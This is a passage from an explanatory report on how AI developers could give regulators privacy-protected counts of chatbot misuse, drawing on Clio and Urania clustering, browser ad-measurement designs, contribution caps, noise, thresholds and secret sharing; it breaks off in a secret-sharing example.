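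An AI judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so its preference is weak evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might notice the missing detail more than the judge did. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". This was perhaps because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list, and a new kind of scam could be lost from the summaries in the same way.

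Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could detect a sensitive conversation from the published summaries. They invented 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive health matter. In 200 runs, half of which included that conversation, they measured how closely any summary resembled it and used that to guess whether it was included. They scored the guesses by AUC, the probability that a run with the conversation gets a higher score than a run without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio.

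The experiment is weak evidence about either system. With 100 runs of each kind, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.04, so the two scores are hard to tell apart. Urania's ε was 21, which made the formal guarantee almost meaningless, because it allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of more than a billion depending on whether the conversation is included. Liu and colleagues also accept that a more sophisticated attack might do better against either system.

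### Choosing the concepts in advance

Clusters also make counting harder because they come from the data and change with it. Razeghi points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (September 2026) that two runs may divide the same activity differently, so their clusters need not correspond. His alternative starts with a list of concepts that someone writes without looking at the private text. Software gives each text weights for at most a few of these concepts, and the weights add up to no more than one. The system sums the weights for each concept, adds noise and selects the concepts with the largest totals. These concepts and their noisy totals form the "semantic plan", from which a language model writes a report. A separate program rejects any report with a number, comparison or ranking that the plan does not support.

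Razeghi's system also protects people who have many conversations better than Urania does. In Urania, they can affect where the cluster centres lie and which keywords appear in several clusters. In Razeghi's system, software can first add up each user's weights and scale them down if the sum exceeds a limit. Suppose each of the parcel group's 150 conversations has a weight of one for fraud. If the limit is one per account, the group's 20 accounts add 20 to the fraud total instead of 150. The cap in effect turns a count of conversations into a count of accounts, so the regulator would have to know about the cap to understand the number.

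Weights are similarly hard to interpret. If a conversation counts as half fraud and half translation, the fraud total is no longer a number of conversations. A developer could avoid this by placing each conversation in exactly one category.

Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints, beauty-product reviews and restaurant reviews, but not on chatbot conversations. When the system added noise to every concept before choosing the top ten, it kept most of the weight of the true top ten. But when Razeghi planted only a few texts about a known concept, that concept seldom made the list. Serious misuse is much rarer than requests for help with code or emails, so a top ten of everything people do with a chatbot would probably leave it out.

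A regulator wouldn't need a top ten, though, because the developer could publish the noisy total for every category on the list with no further loss of privacy. If each conversation adds at most one across all categories, the noise in each category is typically about 1 at an ε of 1, however many categories there are, so a category with 40 conversations would still be visible. The regulator might not need a written report either. On the complaints, an AI judge scored summaries based on a plain noisy tally of issue categories at least as highly as those from Razeghi's system. But the comparison used only three summaries per method, and the judge checked each summary only against the numbers behind it.

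Google combined clusters with fixed questions in a study, published in November 2026, of how people make images with its Gemini chatbot. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations containing 5.2 million prompts. They used Urania to suggest a set of uses, then wrote definitions for five broad categories, such as product images for online shops. Within these categories they selected about 800 clusters, each with at least 50 conversations. A model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about the conversations, such as whether the user wanted a person removed from a picture.

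Fixed questions could measure fairly rare requests. Even in Pakistan and the United States, which ranked highest, only 0.7% of conversations asked for an image in the style of a meme. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, low enough that someone's certainty about one conversation could rise only from 50% to about 51%. Random sampling probably lowered ε a lot, because an outsider doesn't know which conversations are in the sample. If Google had sampled one conversation in a thousand, an analysis with an ε of about 3.7 would have given each conversation the protection of an ε of 0.04.

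Some of the study's limits would matter more in misuse reporting. Nobody at Google read the prompts, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues couldn't check the model's labels, and they describe their results as directional. They couldn't tell whether the same person came back, so fifty conversations by one user looked like fifty by different people. They also studied what users asked for but not the images Gemini made. With only that data, a regulator couldn't tell attempted misuse from successful misuse. Developers that already let authorised staff read flagged conversations could check a sample of labels and record refusals.

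### Comparing companies and years

Clustering can reveal a kind of misuse that nobody has named, while a fixed list lets a regulator check whether a known kind has become more common. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of each. Discovering categories privately can miss uncommon ones, because too few conversations fall into them to pass the privacy threshold. A list written in advance depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The paper's system looks for categories in the data and then asks a model to suggest what is missing. On WildChat, it was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest alternative at answering factual questions about the dataset. But the final list depends partly on the data, so two companies using the system could end up with different categories.

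Suppose one developer's clusters this year include "fake parcel messages" and "fraudulent marketplace listings", with 3,000 and 2,000 conversations. Next year it finds a single cluster of 6,000 called "deceptive consumer messages". Fraud may have risen by 1,000 conversations, or the new cluster may include conversations that were previously grouped elsewhere. Comparison is even harder if a second developer has a cluster called "online scams". If both had counted "requests for text meant to trick a real person into paying", the regulator could at least compare counts of the same kind of request.

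Clusters also leave the developer with more decisions about what to publish. In its pilot, Anthropic shared most clusters that showed misuse but withheld or edited those describing how users got around its safeguards. This precaution was reasonable and affected less than 5% of the clusters in each study, but a company with something to hide could use the same discretion to conceal it. The cluster titles also need to be read with caution, because Anthropic's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic warns that descriptions sometimes "assume the worst".

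Developers could use existing tools to count conversations in a fixed list of categories. Anthropic Insights tallies answers to multiple-choice questions and groups answers to open-ended ones, and Google Research's system for the Recorder app labels transcripts and produces a noisy histogram. The list would still need an "other" category and regular updates. If scams using cloned voices appeared, the first sign might be a rise in conversations counted under "other fraud". Clustering could then help the developer find what those conversations had in common, and the regulator could add a category.

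If the list of misuse definitions changed, the regulator couldn't reliably compare new counts with those from earlier years unless developers counted one year's conversations under both the old and new definitions. If the old definitions gave 5,000 fraud conversations and the new ones gave 5,600, the regulator would know that the extra 600 came from the new definitions. It could then compare the following year's total with 5,600.

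## Capping contributions, adding noise and limiting repeated releases

Publishing the exact number of conversations in a category could expose someone. Before publishing, a developer has to decide how much any one user can add to the count, how much noise will hide that amount, and how often to release figures about the same people. Browser engineers had to settle these questions for ads, first in Chrome's former Attribution Reporting API (the functions that websites called to measure their ads) and then in the W3C draft.

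### One purchase in Chrome's system

When the blog showed its Thanksgiving ad on 18 November, Chrome stored the impression and started a tally for it at zero. Suppose the reader bought $70 sneakers two days later. The shop's page asked for a report, and Chrome matched the purchase to the ad. As Ghazi and colleagues describe, the report contained a label (such as "Thanksgiving: shoes-value") and a whole number (here 70), and Chrome encrypted both.

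Chrome also added the 70 to the ad's tally, which had a contribution cap of 65,536. All the purchases that followed one ad could therefore together add at most 65,536 units across all of the shop's totals. If a purchase would have taken the tally over the cap, Chrome sent an empty report instead.

The aggregation service checked that it had not already used any of the shop's reports, then added up the values under each label. It drew the noise for each total from a discrete Laplace distribution, in which the probability of adding the whole number k is

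Pr[noise = k] = (e^a − 1)/(e^a + 1) × e^(−a|k|), where a = ε/65,536

The small-town table used this formula with a = 0.69. Chrome's a was thousands of times smaller, so large amounts of noise were far more likely. The scale of the noise is 1/a, which is 65,536/ε for Chrome. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is about 1.4 times the scale.

This method of adding noise, called the Laplace mechanism, needs a scale that grows with the cap because the noise has to hide the most that one ad could contribute. Removing an ad moves a total by at most 65,536 units, which changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^(a × 65,536), or e^ε. If the ad contributed to several totals, the changes still add up to no more than 65,536, so the same limit holds for all the totals together.

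Google's *Working with noise* recommends starting with ε at 10, which gives a standard deviation of about 9,300 units, or $9,300 if the shop records one unit per dollar. A report worth 70 units would disappear in that much noise. *Optimizing Hierarchical Queries for the Attribution Reporting API* (Dawson, Ghazi and colleagues, 2023) solves this by scaling values up to the cap. A shop that wants to count purchases gives each one a value of 65,536, then divides the noisy total by 65,536. The standard deviation is then about 1.4/ε purchases, or 0.14 at an ε of 10.

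If the shop wants to count each purchase in three totals, for example by campaign, city and day, it has to split the allowance three ways, leaving 21,845 units for each. The noise added to each total stays the same, but a purchase adds only a third as many units, so the standard deviation of the noise, measured in purchases, rises to about 4.2/ε.

Scaling up also means that a second purchase after the same ad adds nothing, because the first has used the whole allowance. A shop whose customers often buy twice would get totals that are too low. Unlike noise, this bias doesn't become less important as the shop collects more data. If a tenth of purchases are second purchases, the cap leaves out a tenth of purchases whether the shop has a hundred customers or a million. The shop could count two purchases per ad by giving each half the allowance, but that would double the noise. Aksu, Ghazi and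 colleagues (2024) developed algorithms for dividing up the allowance, since the best split depends on the shop's data.

### An ε of 64

Advertising companies could choose any ε up to 64. At 64, the formal guarantee means almost nothing, because it allows a result to be about 6 × 10^27 times as likely if a purchase followed the ad as if it didn't. The noise in a count of purchases would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the shop could almost always recover the exact count by rounding the published number. If it already knew whether 39 of 40 customers had seen the ad, it could work out whether the fortieth had.

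Even at this setting, the shop couldn't read individual reports, one ad couldn't add more than the cap, and the shop couldn't put the same report through the service twice. A company could choose a much lower ε, but the people whose purchases it measured had no say in the choice. Google's *Aggregation Service* explains that Google kept the range up to 64 "to facilitate experimentation and feedback".

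Even a low ε protected only one ad at a time. If removing one ad can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, removing ten can change it by up to e^(10ε). Someone who saw ten of the shop's ads at an ε of 1 each therefore had a weaker guarantee, an ε of 10, for all ten.

A regulator would need to know both ε and the privacy unit before relying on a developer's statement that its misuse counts are differentially private. At an ε of 64, that statement could be true even if anyone could recover the exact counts by rounding the published numbers.

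### A weekly budget in each browser

The W3C draft limits the total ε that a site can use. Each browser profile keeps a separate privacy budget for every conversion site and every week of stored ads, so the privacy unit is the combination of profile, site and week. The shoe shop has one budget for the ads a reader saw this week and another for next week's ads, while a hat shop has its own budgets. W3C would ideally protect a whole person, but someone with a phone and a laptop has two sets of budgets. The draft calls the choice of a week "largely arbitrary".

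The method for spending these budgets comes from *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the shop allows for purchases of up to $100 and requests a report with an ε of 1. The noise has to hide a $100 purchase, but the reader spent only $70, so the browser deducts 0.7 instead of 1. It makes this deduction for every week in which it finds a relevant ad, and none for the other weeks. The W3C draft halves the deduction if the search covers only the current week. In a longer search, removing one week's ads can move credit from one total to another, which changes two totals instead of one.

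If a week's budget is too low, the browser ignores that week's ads but still returns an encrypted report. It can't reveal to the shop that the budget has run out, because that would show that the person had seen relevant ads. Suppose 1,000 purchases followed ads, but 100 of them happened in browsers with no budget left. The shop would get a total of about 900, with no sign that anything was missing. Frequent shoppers use up their budgets fastest, so the shop would miss more of its best customers' purchases.

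Tholoniat and colleagues propose detecting this bias by adding an encrypted flag to each report. The flag is 1 if an exhausted budget might have changed the result and 0 otherwise. The aggregation service returns a noisy count of the flags, which the shop uses to calculate an upper limit on the error. This count also uses some of the privacy budget. The W3C draft also has each browser start its week at a random hour so that budgets don't all run low at the same time.

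### When sites share the same visitors

Separate budgets for each site don't stop companies from combining what they learn about the same person. The W3C draft therefore adds a global weekly budget for each browser, which all sites share. Browser makers choose the amounts. In an example from *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), each site has a budget of 0.5 and the global budget is 4, enough for eight sites to use their full budgets.

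The per-site budgets are the main protection, but their guarantee depends on two assumptions. W3C concludes that "neither assumption can hold in practice".

The first is that one site's results don't affect the data that another site measures later. But suppose the shoe shop learns that its ads work well on a news site and outbids the hat shop for space there. Readers now see shoe ads instead of hat ads, so the hat shop's later totals depend partly on what the shoe shop learned, and the hat shop's budget doesn't account for that.

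The second assumption is that one site's requests don't affect the reports that other sites get. A global budget rules this out, because a browser that has used up its budget returns empty reports to every site.

*Big Bird* proves that either problem can take a site's privacy loss above its budget even if no companies cooperate. In the worst case, if a site with a budget of ε shares visitors with n others, its loss is at least ε + nε′ for some positive ε′. To prove this for shared budgets, Tholoniat and colleagues imagine many sites that each ask one question and then a second only if the first answer is high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the true value is high, so another site can learn something about that value from whether its own request succeeds. The proof doesn't show that the extra loss would be large in ordinary use, but differential privacy is supposed to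 cover the worst case.

The global budget doesn't have these weaknesses, because it limits what all the sites learn together. But to leave enough for many sites, browsers have to set it so high that it gives weak protection by itself. An attacker could also exhaust it by registering dozens of websites and sending a visitor through all of them after one click. If each site used up its own budget, honest shops would get empty reports for the rest of the week. To prevent this, *Big Bird* limits how much of the global budget any one site can use, and how many new sites can start using it after a single click. The W3C draft has adopted this design.

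### Conversation, account or organisation

A developer that publishes a misuse count has to choose what its privacy guarantee protects. For example, it could publish the number of conversations about fraud with an ε of 0.1.

| Privacy unit | What the noise hides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | One conversation | Someone with 50 conversations in the count has a guarantee of only 5 |
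| Account | Everything one account did | Someone with two accounts has a guarantee of only 0.2 |
| Organisation | Everything that a business customer's staff or users did | A cap removes most of a large customer's events |

The account is usually the best unit to protect, because people care about everything they have told a chatbot, not just one conversation. Protecting single conversations would do little for the heaviest users, since an ε of 5 is very weak protection.

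Using the account as the privacy unit causes problems when a business builds its own product on the developer's model. A tutoring company might send a million pupils' conversations through one account. Every pupil would be protected, but a cap of 10 would count at most ten of their harmful conversations. If the company passes on an identifier for each pupil, the developer could treat each pupil as an account. Otherwise, the developer could count business traffic separately and protect individual conversations there, as long as it told the regulator that this guarantee is weaker.

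Protecting the whole organisation would also hide whether a particular hospital or bank contributed to the count. That may matter for commercial confidentiality, but it gives little extra privacy to an employee whose own account the noise already protects.

### What a cap removes

The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε if each account can add one event, and about 14/ε if each can add ten, because it then has to hide ten events. Even with a cap of ten, an account with 5,000 harmful events counts as 10.

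To see how much this can matter, imagine 950 accounts with one harmful event each, 49 with 20 each, and one with 5,000. The true total is 6,930. With ε at 1, the developer would get these results:

| Cap per account | Total before noise | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1,450 | 14 |
| 100 | 2,030 | 140 |
| 5,000 | 6,930 | 7,100 |

A low cap gives the developer a precise total that leaves out most of the events, while a cap of 5,000 counts every event but adds noise larger than the total. Every cap in between still produces a typical error of at least 4,100 from bias and noise combined.

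Low caps also hide changes in the worst accounts. If the largest account went from 5,000 harmful events to 50,000, a total that counts at most 10 events per account would stay the same. The regulator might conclude that misuse was stable even though one group had automated its fraud.

The developer could instead group accounts by how many harmful events they had and report the number in each group. In this example, the true counts would be 950 accounts with one event, 49 with between 2 and 100, and one with more than 100. Each account falls into only one group, so the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4. The regulator could see that about 50 accounts had more than one event, but it couldn't tell whether one account or none had more than 100. Differential privacy is meant to hide a single account, so a developer that finds one account responsible for most of the harm would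 have to report it to the authorities individually.

An account can also fall into several categories, just as a purchase can count towards several totals. If one account can add an event each to fraud, hacking and self-harm, the standard deviation of the noise in each category rises from 1.4/ε to 4.2/ε. The developer could avoid the extra noise by counting each account only under its most serious category, but the counts for the other categories would then be too low.

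The developer holds the full data, so it can check how much each cap would remove, whereas the shoe shop can't see what the browsers left out. The developer could also publish a noisy count of the accounts that reached the cap, although this would use some of the privacy budget, as the flags do in *Cookie Monster*.

### Four reports a year

Privacy losses add up when a developer publishes several results about the same people, a rule called basic composition. Four quarterly reports with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of up to 4 for an account that appears in all of them. Someone who began 50% sure that the account was involved in fraud throughout the year could become 98% sure after all four reports, compared with 73% after one. For hundreds of releases, more advanced calculations can give a smaller total if the developer accepts a small δ, but they barely reduce it for four.

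To keep the year's total ε at 1, the developer has to use 0.25 for each quarter. This makes the noise in every report four times as large, raising the standard deviation of a count of accounts from 1.4 to 5.7.

Regulators will often care more about changes than about single counts, and a change includes the noise from two reports. Suppose the count of fraud accounts goes from 40 to 52. With an ε of 1 per quarter, noise alone would almost never produce a change that large. With an ε of 0.25, it would do so about one time in eight. For a category with thousands of accounts, the extra noise would hardly matter.

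A developer could avoid the extra noise by giving every quarter a new budget of 1, much as the W3C draft sets a new budget every week. The guarantee would then cover what an account did in one quarter, not what it did all year. With a new budget every week, a browser's privacy loss to one shop could reach 52 times the weekly ε over a year. An ε therefore means little unless the developer also states the period it covers.

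The developer should also be careful about copying how browsers use their privacy budgets. In *Cookie Monster*, a browser with no relevant ads uses none of its budget, which saves budget because most ads never lead to a purchase. In a misuse count, only accounts with harmful events would use any. Suppose each account has a yearly budget of 1 and each quarterly report uses 0.5. A thousand accounts that commit fraud all year would run out after two quarters, and the developer would have to leave them out of later reports. It would report about 1,000 fraud accounts in each of the first two quarters and about zero in the next two, although the fraud had continued. The developer can avoid this by deducting the same amount from every account's budget, whether or not the account did anything harmful. Once the budget runs out, the developer refuses further questions instead of silently dropping the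 worst offenders from the answers.

### Follow-up questions

A regulator that sees fraud rising will want to break it down by location, language and type. Each new answer about the same accounts uses more of the privacy budget. Without a limit, the regulator could ask the same question 100 times at an ε of 1, for a combined ε of 100, and average the answers, which would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14.

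If each account belongs to only one region, the developer can publish counts for all fifty regions using no more of the privacy budget than a single count would, just as it can with categories that don't overlap. A later breakdown by language would use more of the budget, because every account would then appear in a second set of counts.

The regulator can also lose accuracy by requesting totals in the wrong order. With an ε of 1 for the fifty regions, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, but the noise in their sum, the national total, has a standard deviation of about 10. If the developer instead uses half of the ε for a separate national count, the standard deviation is about 2.8 for the national total and for each region. This is better if the national figure matters most, but the regulator can't request a more accurate total after using the whole privacy budget on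 the regions.

Dawson and colleagues developed a method for reconciling national and regional counts that don't agree. It averages the national count with the sum of the regional counts, giving more weight to the more precise one, and then adjusts the regional counts so that they add up to that average. This is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

It would help to agree on the main questions before the year begins and save part of the privacy budget for unexpected ones. If a developer plans quarterly counts that use 0.8 in total, it has 0.2 left for one urgent follow-up. The noise in that answer would have a standard deviation of about 7 accounts, so the answer could confirm a large new fraud campaign but probably not a small one. A correction also uses budget if the developer recounts the data and draws new noise.

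### Several regulators

The same user can be counted in reports to several regulators. California's yearly count of crisis notices isn't limited to Californians, and other governments could ask for worldwide figures too. If three regulators each get a different count of the same accounts, each with an ε of 1, anyone who obtained all three reports could combine them, for a total ε of up to 3.

Giving every regulator the same noisy number uses the least privacy budget. Sharing a published figure reveals nothing new, so three regulators can use it for a total ε of 1. If they need different definitions of fraud, the developer could give each a third of the budget, but this would raise the standard deviation of a count of accounts from 1.4 to 4.2. Common definitions would therefore make the figures more accurate.

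Separate budgets for each regulator would have the same weaknesses as separate budgets for shops, since the proofs in *Big Bird* aren't specific to advertising. If one regulator sees a high count and persuades the developer to add a safeguard, the safeguard changes what users do, so the next regulator's count also depends on what the first one learned. A single budget for all regulators would account for this dependence.

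Each regulator should get a fixed share of the privacy budget, so that one regulator's questions can't affect another's remaining budget. If the budget were first-come, first-served and regulators usually asked follow-up questions after a high count, a refusal could reveal to another regulator that the earlier count had been high. Fixed shares would also stop one regulator from using up the whole budget early in the year. The developer knows who the regulators are, so it wouldn't need the defences that browsers need against people who register dozens of fake sites.

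The privacy budget also has to cover the developer's other publications. An exact count has no finite ε, so publishing one about the same accounts breaks the formal guarantee, however much noise the developer adds to other figures. California's notice totals are exact, so a developer that also published a noisy count of self-harm conversations couldn't claim a differential privacy guarantee for the two together.

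## Withholding small counts

A count with noise added is less exact but still shows roughly how large the true number is. A developer can also set a threshold, a size below which it withholds the count or gives less detail. Ad systems use several kinds of threshold, and American companies use something similar when they report secret government requests. A threshold that works well for counting shoe sales could hide the kinds of AI misuse that worry a regulator most.

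### A minimum number of reports

Under the W3C draft, a shop chooses which encrypted reports to send to the aggregation service as one batch. If it could send a single report, the result would be one customer's value plus noise. W3C therefore sets a minimum of 20 reports per batch, and the service checks that a batch has enough reports before it returns a total.

The minimum protects people less than it may seem to, because it applies to reports rather than people. The browser returns a report whether or not the customer saw an ad, so a batch of 20 could contain 19 empty reports. One customer who buys 20 times could also fill a batch alone. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), the draft internet standard that W3C uses for aggregation, doesn't recommend a number, because the right minimum depends on the data and on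 whether the service adds noise. It suggests checking that each batch includes enough different people, where the system can verify who they are.

For a misuse count, the equivalent would be a minimum number of accounts examined. A developer that examines a million accounts would always meet this minimum, even if only one of them fell into the category. The minimum would matter more for breakdowns, where it could stop a developer from publishing figures about a village or company with only a handful of accounts.

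### Categories that nobody listed in advance

In Chrome's system, the shop had to list the labels it wanted totals for, such as "Thanksgiving: shoes-value". The service returned a noisy total for every label on the list. But a label could be any 128-bit string, so an advertiser that combined many details about ads, places and devices couldn't list every combination. Google proposed a second mode, called key discovery, in which the service would find the labels in the reports.

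Noise alone isn't enough in this mode, because a label can reveal something just by appearing. Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a fake letter from a particular primary school, and the developer publishes a category called "fake letters from Hill Road school". The category could not have appeared without that user, so everyone learns that somebody asked for such a letter, whether the number beside it is 1 or 3.

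The service would therefore publish a label only if its noisy total was above a threshold τ, for which Ghazi and colleagues give this formula:

τ = Λ₁ × (1 + ln(Λ₀/δ)/ε)

Λ₁ is the contribution cap and Λ₀ is the largest number of categories that one person's data can affect. (In Chrome, the cap applied per ad, not per person.) If each person adds one event to one category, Λ₁ and Λ₀ are both 1. With ε at 1 and δ at one in a million, τ is 1 + ln(1,000,000), or about 14.8. Since the totals are whole numbers, the service publishes a category only if its noisy total is at least 15.

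The noise comes from the discrete Laplace distribution, but the service never draws a value beyond τ in either direction, so here it lies between −14 and 14. A category with one case needs noise of exactly 14 to appear, which happens about four times in ten million. This is the kind of rare failure that δ allows for. Larger categories have these chances:

| True number of cases | Chance that the service withholds the category |
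|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% |
| 12 | 96% |
| 14 | 73% |
| 15 | 27% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

A large AI developer would need a higher threshold, because a δ of one in a million is much too large for 100 million accounts. A δ of one in ten billion would raise τ from 14.8 to about 24. Lowering ε has a bigger effect. If the developer publishes four reports a year with an ε of 0.25 each, τ rises to about 56 with δ still at one in a million. If each account can appear in three categories, τ rises further.

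Ghazi and colleagues say that Chrome's deployed service never offered key discovery, though their privacy proof covers it. The same problem arises whenever a developer takes its categories from users' conversations, as Clio and Urania do.

### Less detail about smaller crowds

Apple's ad measurement system for apps, AdAttributionKit, sends a separate report about each installation instead of a total. The report doesn't include the person's name, but its details could identify them. Suppose the shoe shop releases an app and only one person installs it after seeing an ad in a particular game. If the report identifies the game and shows that the new user made a large purchase, the shop may be able to find that customer in its own records.

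Apple limits this risk with a rule it calls crowd anonymity, under which a report contains more detail when more people have installed the app through similar ads. Adjust's *How SKAdNetwork 4 works* lists the four tiers in the system's predecessor, which Apple used as the basis for AdAttributionKit:

| Tier | What the first report can contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | Two digits of the ad's four-digit source number |
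| 1 | The same two digits, and a rating of the user's activity as low, medium or high |
| 2 | Two to four digits, and a more precise activity value from 0 to 63 |
| 3 | The same as tier 2, plus the app or website that showed the ad |

An ad company might use the first two digits for the campaign, the third for the location and the fourth for the position of the ad. In 2025, Apple added the user's country, but according to Apple's *What's new in AdAttributionKit*, a report includes it only if there have been enough similar conversions in that country.

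Apple doesn't publish how many installations each tier requires. AdExchanger's *Meet SKAdNetwork 4.0, Apple's Updated Attribution API* (2022) noted that the company had never disclosed the threshold or whether it was fixed, and Apple's *AdAttributionKit* still refers only to "the privacy threshold that Apple sets". Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to aim just above a cut-off, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how much protection the tiers give. A regulator could hardly accept the same secrecy from a developer reporting misuse of its models, because the regulator wouldn't know whether a missing category had two accounts or two hundred.

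The tiers are a useful idea for misuse counts. Before version 4, advertisers with too few installations got no activity value, but now they may still get "low", "medium" or "high". Similarly, a developer with only four accounts in "parcel scams in Welsh" could count them under "parcel scams", or under "fraud" if that group was also small. It should mark withheld figures clearly so that nobody reads a blank as zero.

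### A range from 0 to 99

American companies can disclose national security requests only in broad ranges. Anthropic reports, after a one-year delay, that it received between 0 and 99 such requests in 2024, targeting between 0 and 99 accounts. In the same document, it gives exact numbers for ordinary government requests. For example, from July to December 2025 it received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts.

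The ranges mainly protect the government's investigations, not the people whose data it requests. A reader can't tell whether there were any requests at all. Such ranges would be a poor way to report severe misuse. If the number of accounts seeking help with a biological weapon rose from 3 to 90, the developer would report "0 to 99" both times. Ranges can also reveal a single case. If one more account raised the count from 99 to 100, the reported range would change, and anyone who already knew about the other 99 accounts would learn that there was another.

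### Subtracting one table from another

A threshold without noise can fail to protect privacy even when every published count is well above it. In the small-town example, a threshold of 20 would have allowed both counts, 41 and 40, to be published, although the difference between them exposed one resident.

The same thing can happen with two tables for the same month. Suppose a developer withholds any count below 20. Its first table shows that 64 accounts in a county had conversations about self-harm. Its second table breaks the figure down by town:

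| Town | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Easton | 41 |
| Weston | 22 |
| Norton | Withheld |

If every account belongs to one of the three towns, Norton's count must be 64 − 41 − 22, which is 1. The developer could also withhold Weston's count, but a third table, by age or type of account, might let readers work out both. Checking every combination becomes harder as the developer publishes more tables.

Noise solves this problem without such checks. If the developer divides an ε of 1 equally between the two tables, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The subtraction combines the noise from three counts, so the result has a standard deviation of about 5. Someone who calculates that Norton has 1 account can't tell whether the true number is 0, 1 or 6.

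An attacker could also deliberately add reports with known values to a batch and then subtract them from the total, as Geoghegan and colleagues warn. To find out whether a real person is in a small category, an attacker could open 19 accounts and use each one to ask for the same kind of scam. With an exact threshold of 20, the developer would publish the category only if there was at least one real case. Noise would limit what the attacker could learn, even though they knew about every other account in the category.

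Thresholds and noise don't help much when nearly everyone in a group has done the same thing. Suppose a firm pays for 25 chatbot accounts, and the developer reports that all 25 asked how to get round the firm's security software. The group is above a threshold of 20, but the employer now knows that every member of staff asked. If noise changed the count to 24, the employer would still suspect everyone. Neighbours could likewise still draw conclusions about a town where self-harm was common. The developer would have to avoid publishing counts for groups as narrow as one firm's staff.

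### Rare and severe misuse

A threshold removes small categories no matter how serious they are. An advertiser usually loses little from this, since an ad that led to three purchases is unlikely to matter much. But three people trying to make a pathogen could matter more to a regulator than a thousand people writing scam messages. Anthropic accepts this point in its own investigations, turning off Clio's minimum cluster sizes when it looks for misuse.

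The loss also depends on how finely the developer divides its categories. If 100 fraud accounts fall into ten categories of 10 each, a noisy threshold of 14.8 would most likely hide them all. Counts are also lost when misuse is spread across companies. If five developers each have 4 accounts in a severe category, each will withhold its count, and the regulator will see none of the 20 accounts.

If the list of categories is fixed in advance, the developer doesn't need a threshold to hide whether a category exists. It publishes a noisy count for every category, including the empty ones, so no one can learn anything about a user from which categories appear. If each account adds one event to one category and ε is 1, the published count for a category with 9 accounts would be between 7 and 11 about 93% of the time. The noisy threshold would have withheld that count more than 99% of the time.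 The regulator could also add up the figures from the five developers and get about 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.

The regulator could not use these figures to tell one case from none. An empty category might show −1, which readers may find odd. Replacing negative numbers with zero wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it would make the sum of many such figures too high. A long list also produces false alarms. Among 100 empty categories, noise alone would give about four a count of 3 or more, so the regulator should not start an investigation whenever a rare category shows a 3.

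The list has to come from somewhere other than the conversations being counted. If a developer added "poisoning reservoirs" after seeing one user ask about it, the new entry would reveal that someone had asked. Regulators could instead build the list from past crimes and expert advice. The developer could still look for new kinds of misuse by clustering conversations, and publish a category found that way only if its count passed a noisy threshold.

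### Individual reports for the worst cases

When a user appears to be preparing an attack, the police can't wait for a quarterly count, so an individual report is the better tool.

But reporting someone individually takes away all their privacy from the authority that receives the report, and they may only be a novelist or a biology student. A developer therefore has good reason to report only cases its staff have reviewed and found credible. Most of the other cases fall outside incident-reporting laws, which mainly cover serious harm that has already happened.

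A noisy count can show the regulator roughly how many flagged cases the developer did not report. Suppose a developer sends two individual reports about biological weapons in a quarter, and its noisy count of flagged accounts in that category is 31. The regulator can ask what happened to the other 29 or so. The developer may have found that nearly all of them were students, or it may have too few reviewers. The regulator can subtract the two accounts it knows about, but the noise still protects each of the others. If the developer had applied a threshold of 56 to this category, it would have withheld the count, and the regulator would have had only the two reports.

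## Who computes the totals

A person or machine has to add up the true values before noise can hide them. Browser engineers didn't want advertisers or ad companies to do this, because those companies would have seen who bought what after which ad. Chrome's former system therefore relied on protected hardware, while the W3C draft splits each report between two organisations. An AI developer that can read its users' conversations needs neither method. But some businesses now use AI models on the condition that the developer can't keep or read what they type, and counting misuse under that condition is much more like counting purchases in a browser.

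### Protected hardware

Chrome's aggregation service ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides data from whoever operates the machine. Ad companies ran the service in their own cloud accounts, so it had to be secure against them. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data.

The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that depends on a secret inside the chip. If an ad company changed the program to print every report before adding it up, the fingerprint would change too. An outside key service would then withhold the decryption keys, so the company couldn't read the reports.

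The report on the $70 sneakers therefore stayed encrypted until the ad company had loaded it into the aggregation service and the key service had checked the attestation. The aggregation service then released only the noisy totals.

This design requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, because the attestation would be meaningless if the manufacturer secretly helped the ad company. But the hardware can run almost any program, including a language model that reads conversations.

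### Splitting a report between two servers

The W3C draft uses secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces held by separate parties. The draft combines Prio, a method for adding up these pieces, with the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, the draft standard for how browsers and servers exchange them.

Suppose one reader bought shoes after seeing the ad, which counts as 1, and another didn't, which counts as 0. The browsers calculate modulo 11, so the numbers start again from 0 after 10. The buyer's browser picks 7 at random as one piece and then chooses 5 as the other, because 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The other reader's browser picks 3 at random and then chooses 8, because 3 + 8 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11.

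| | Piece for server A | Piece for server B | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who bought shoes | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Reader who didn't | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

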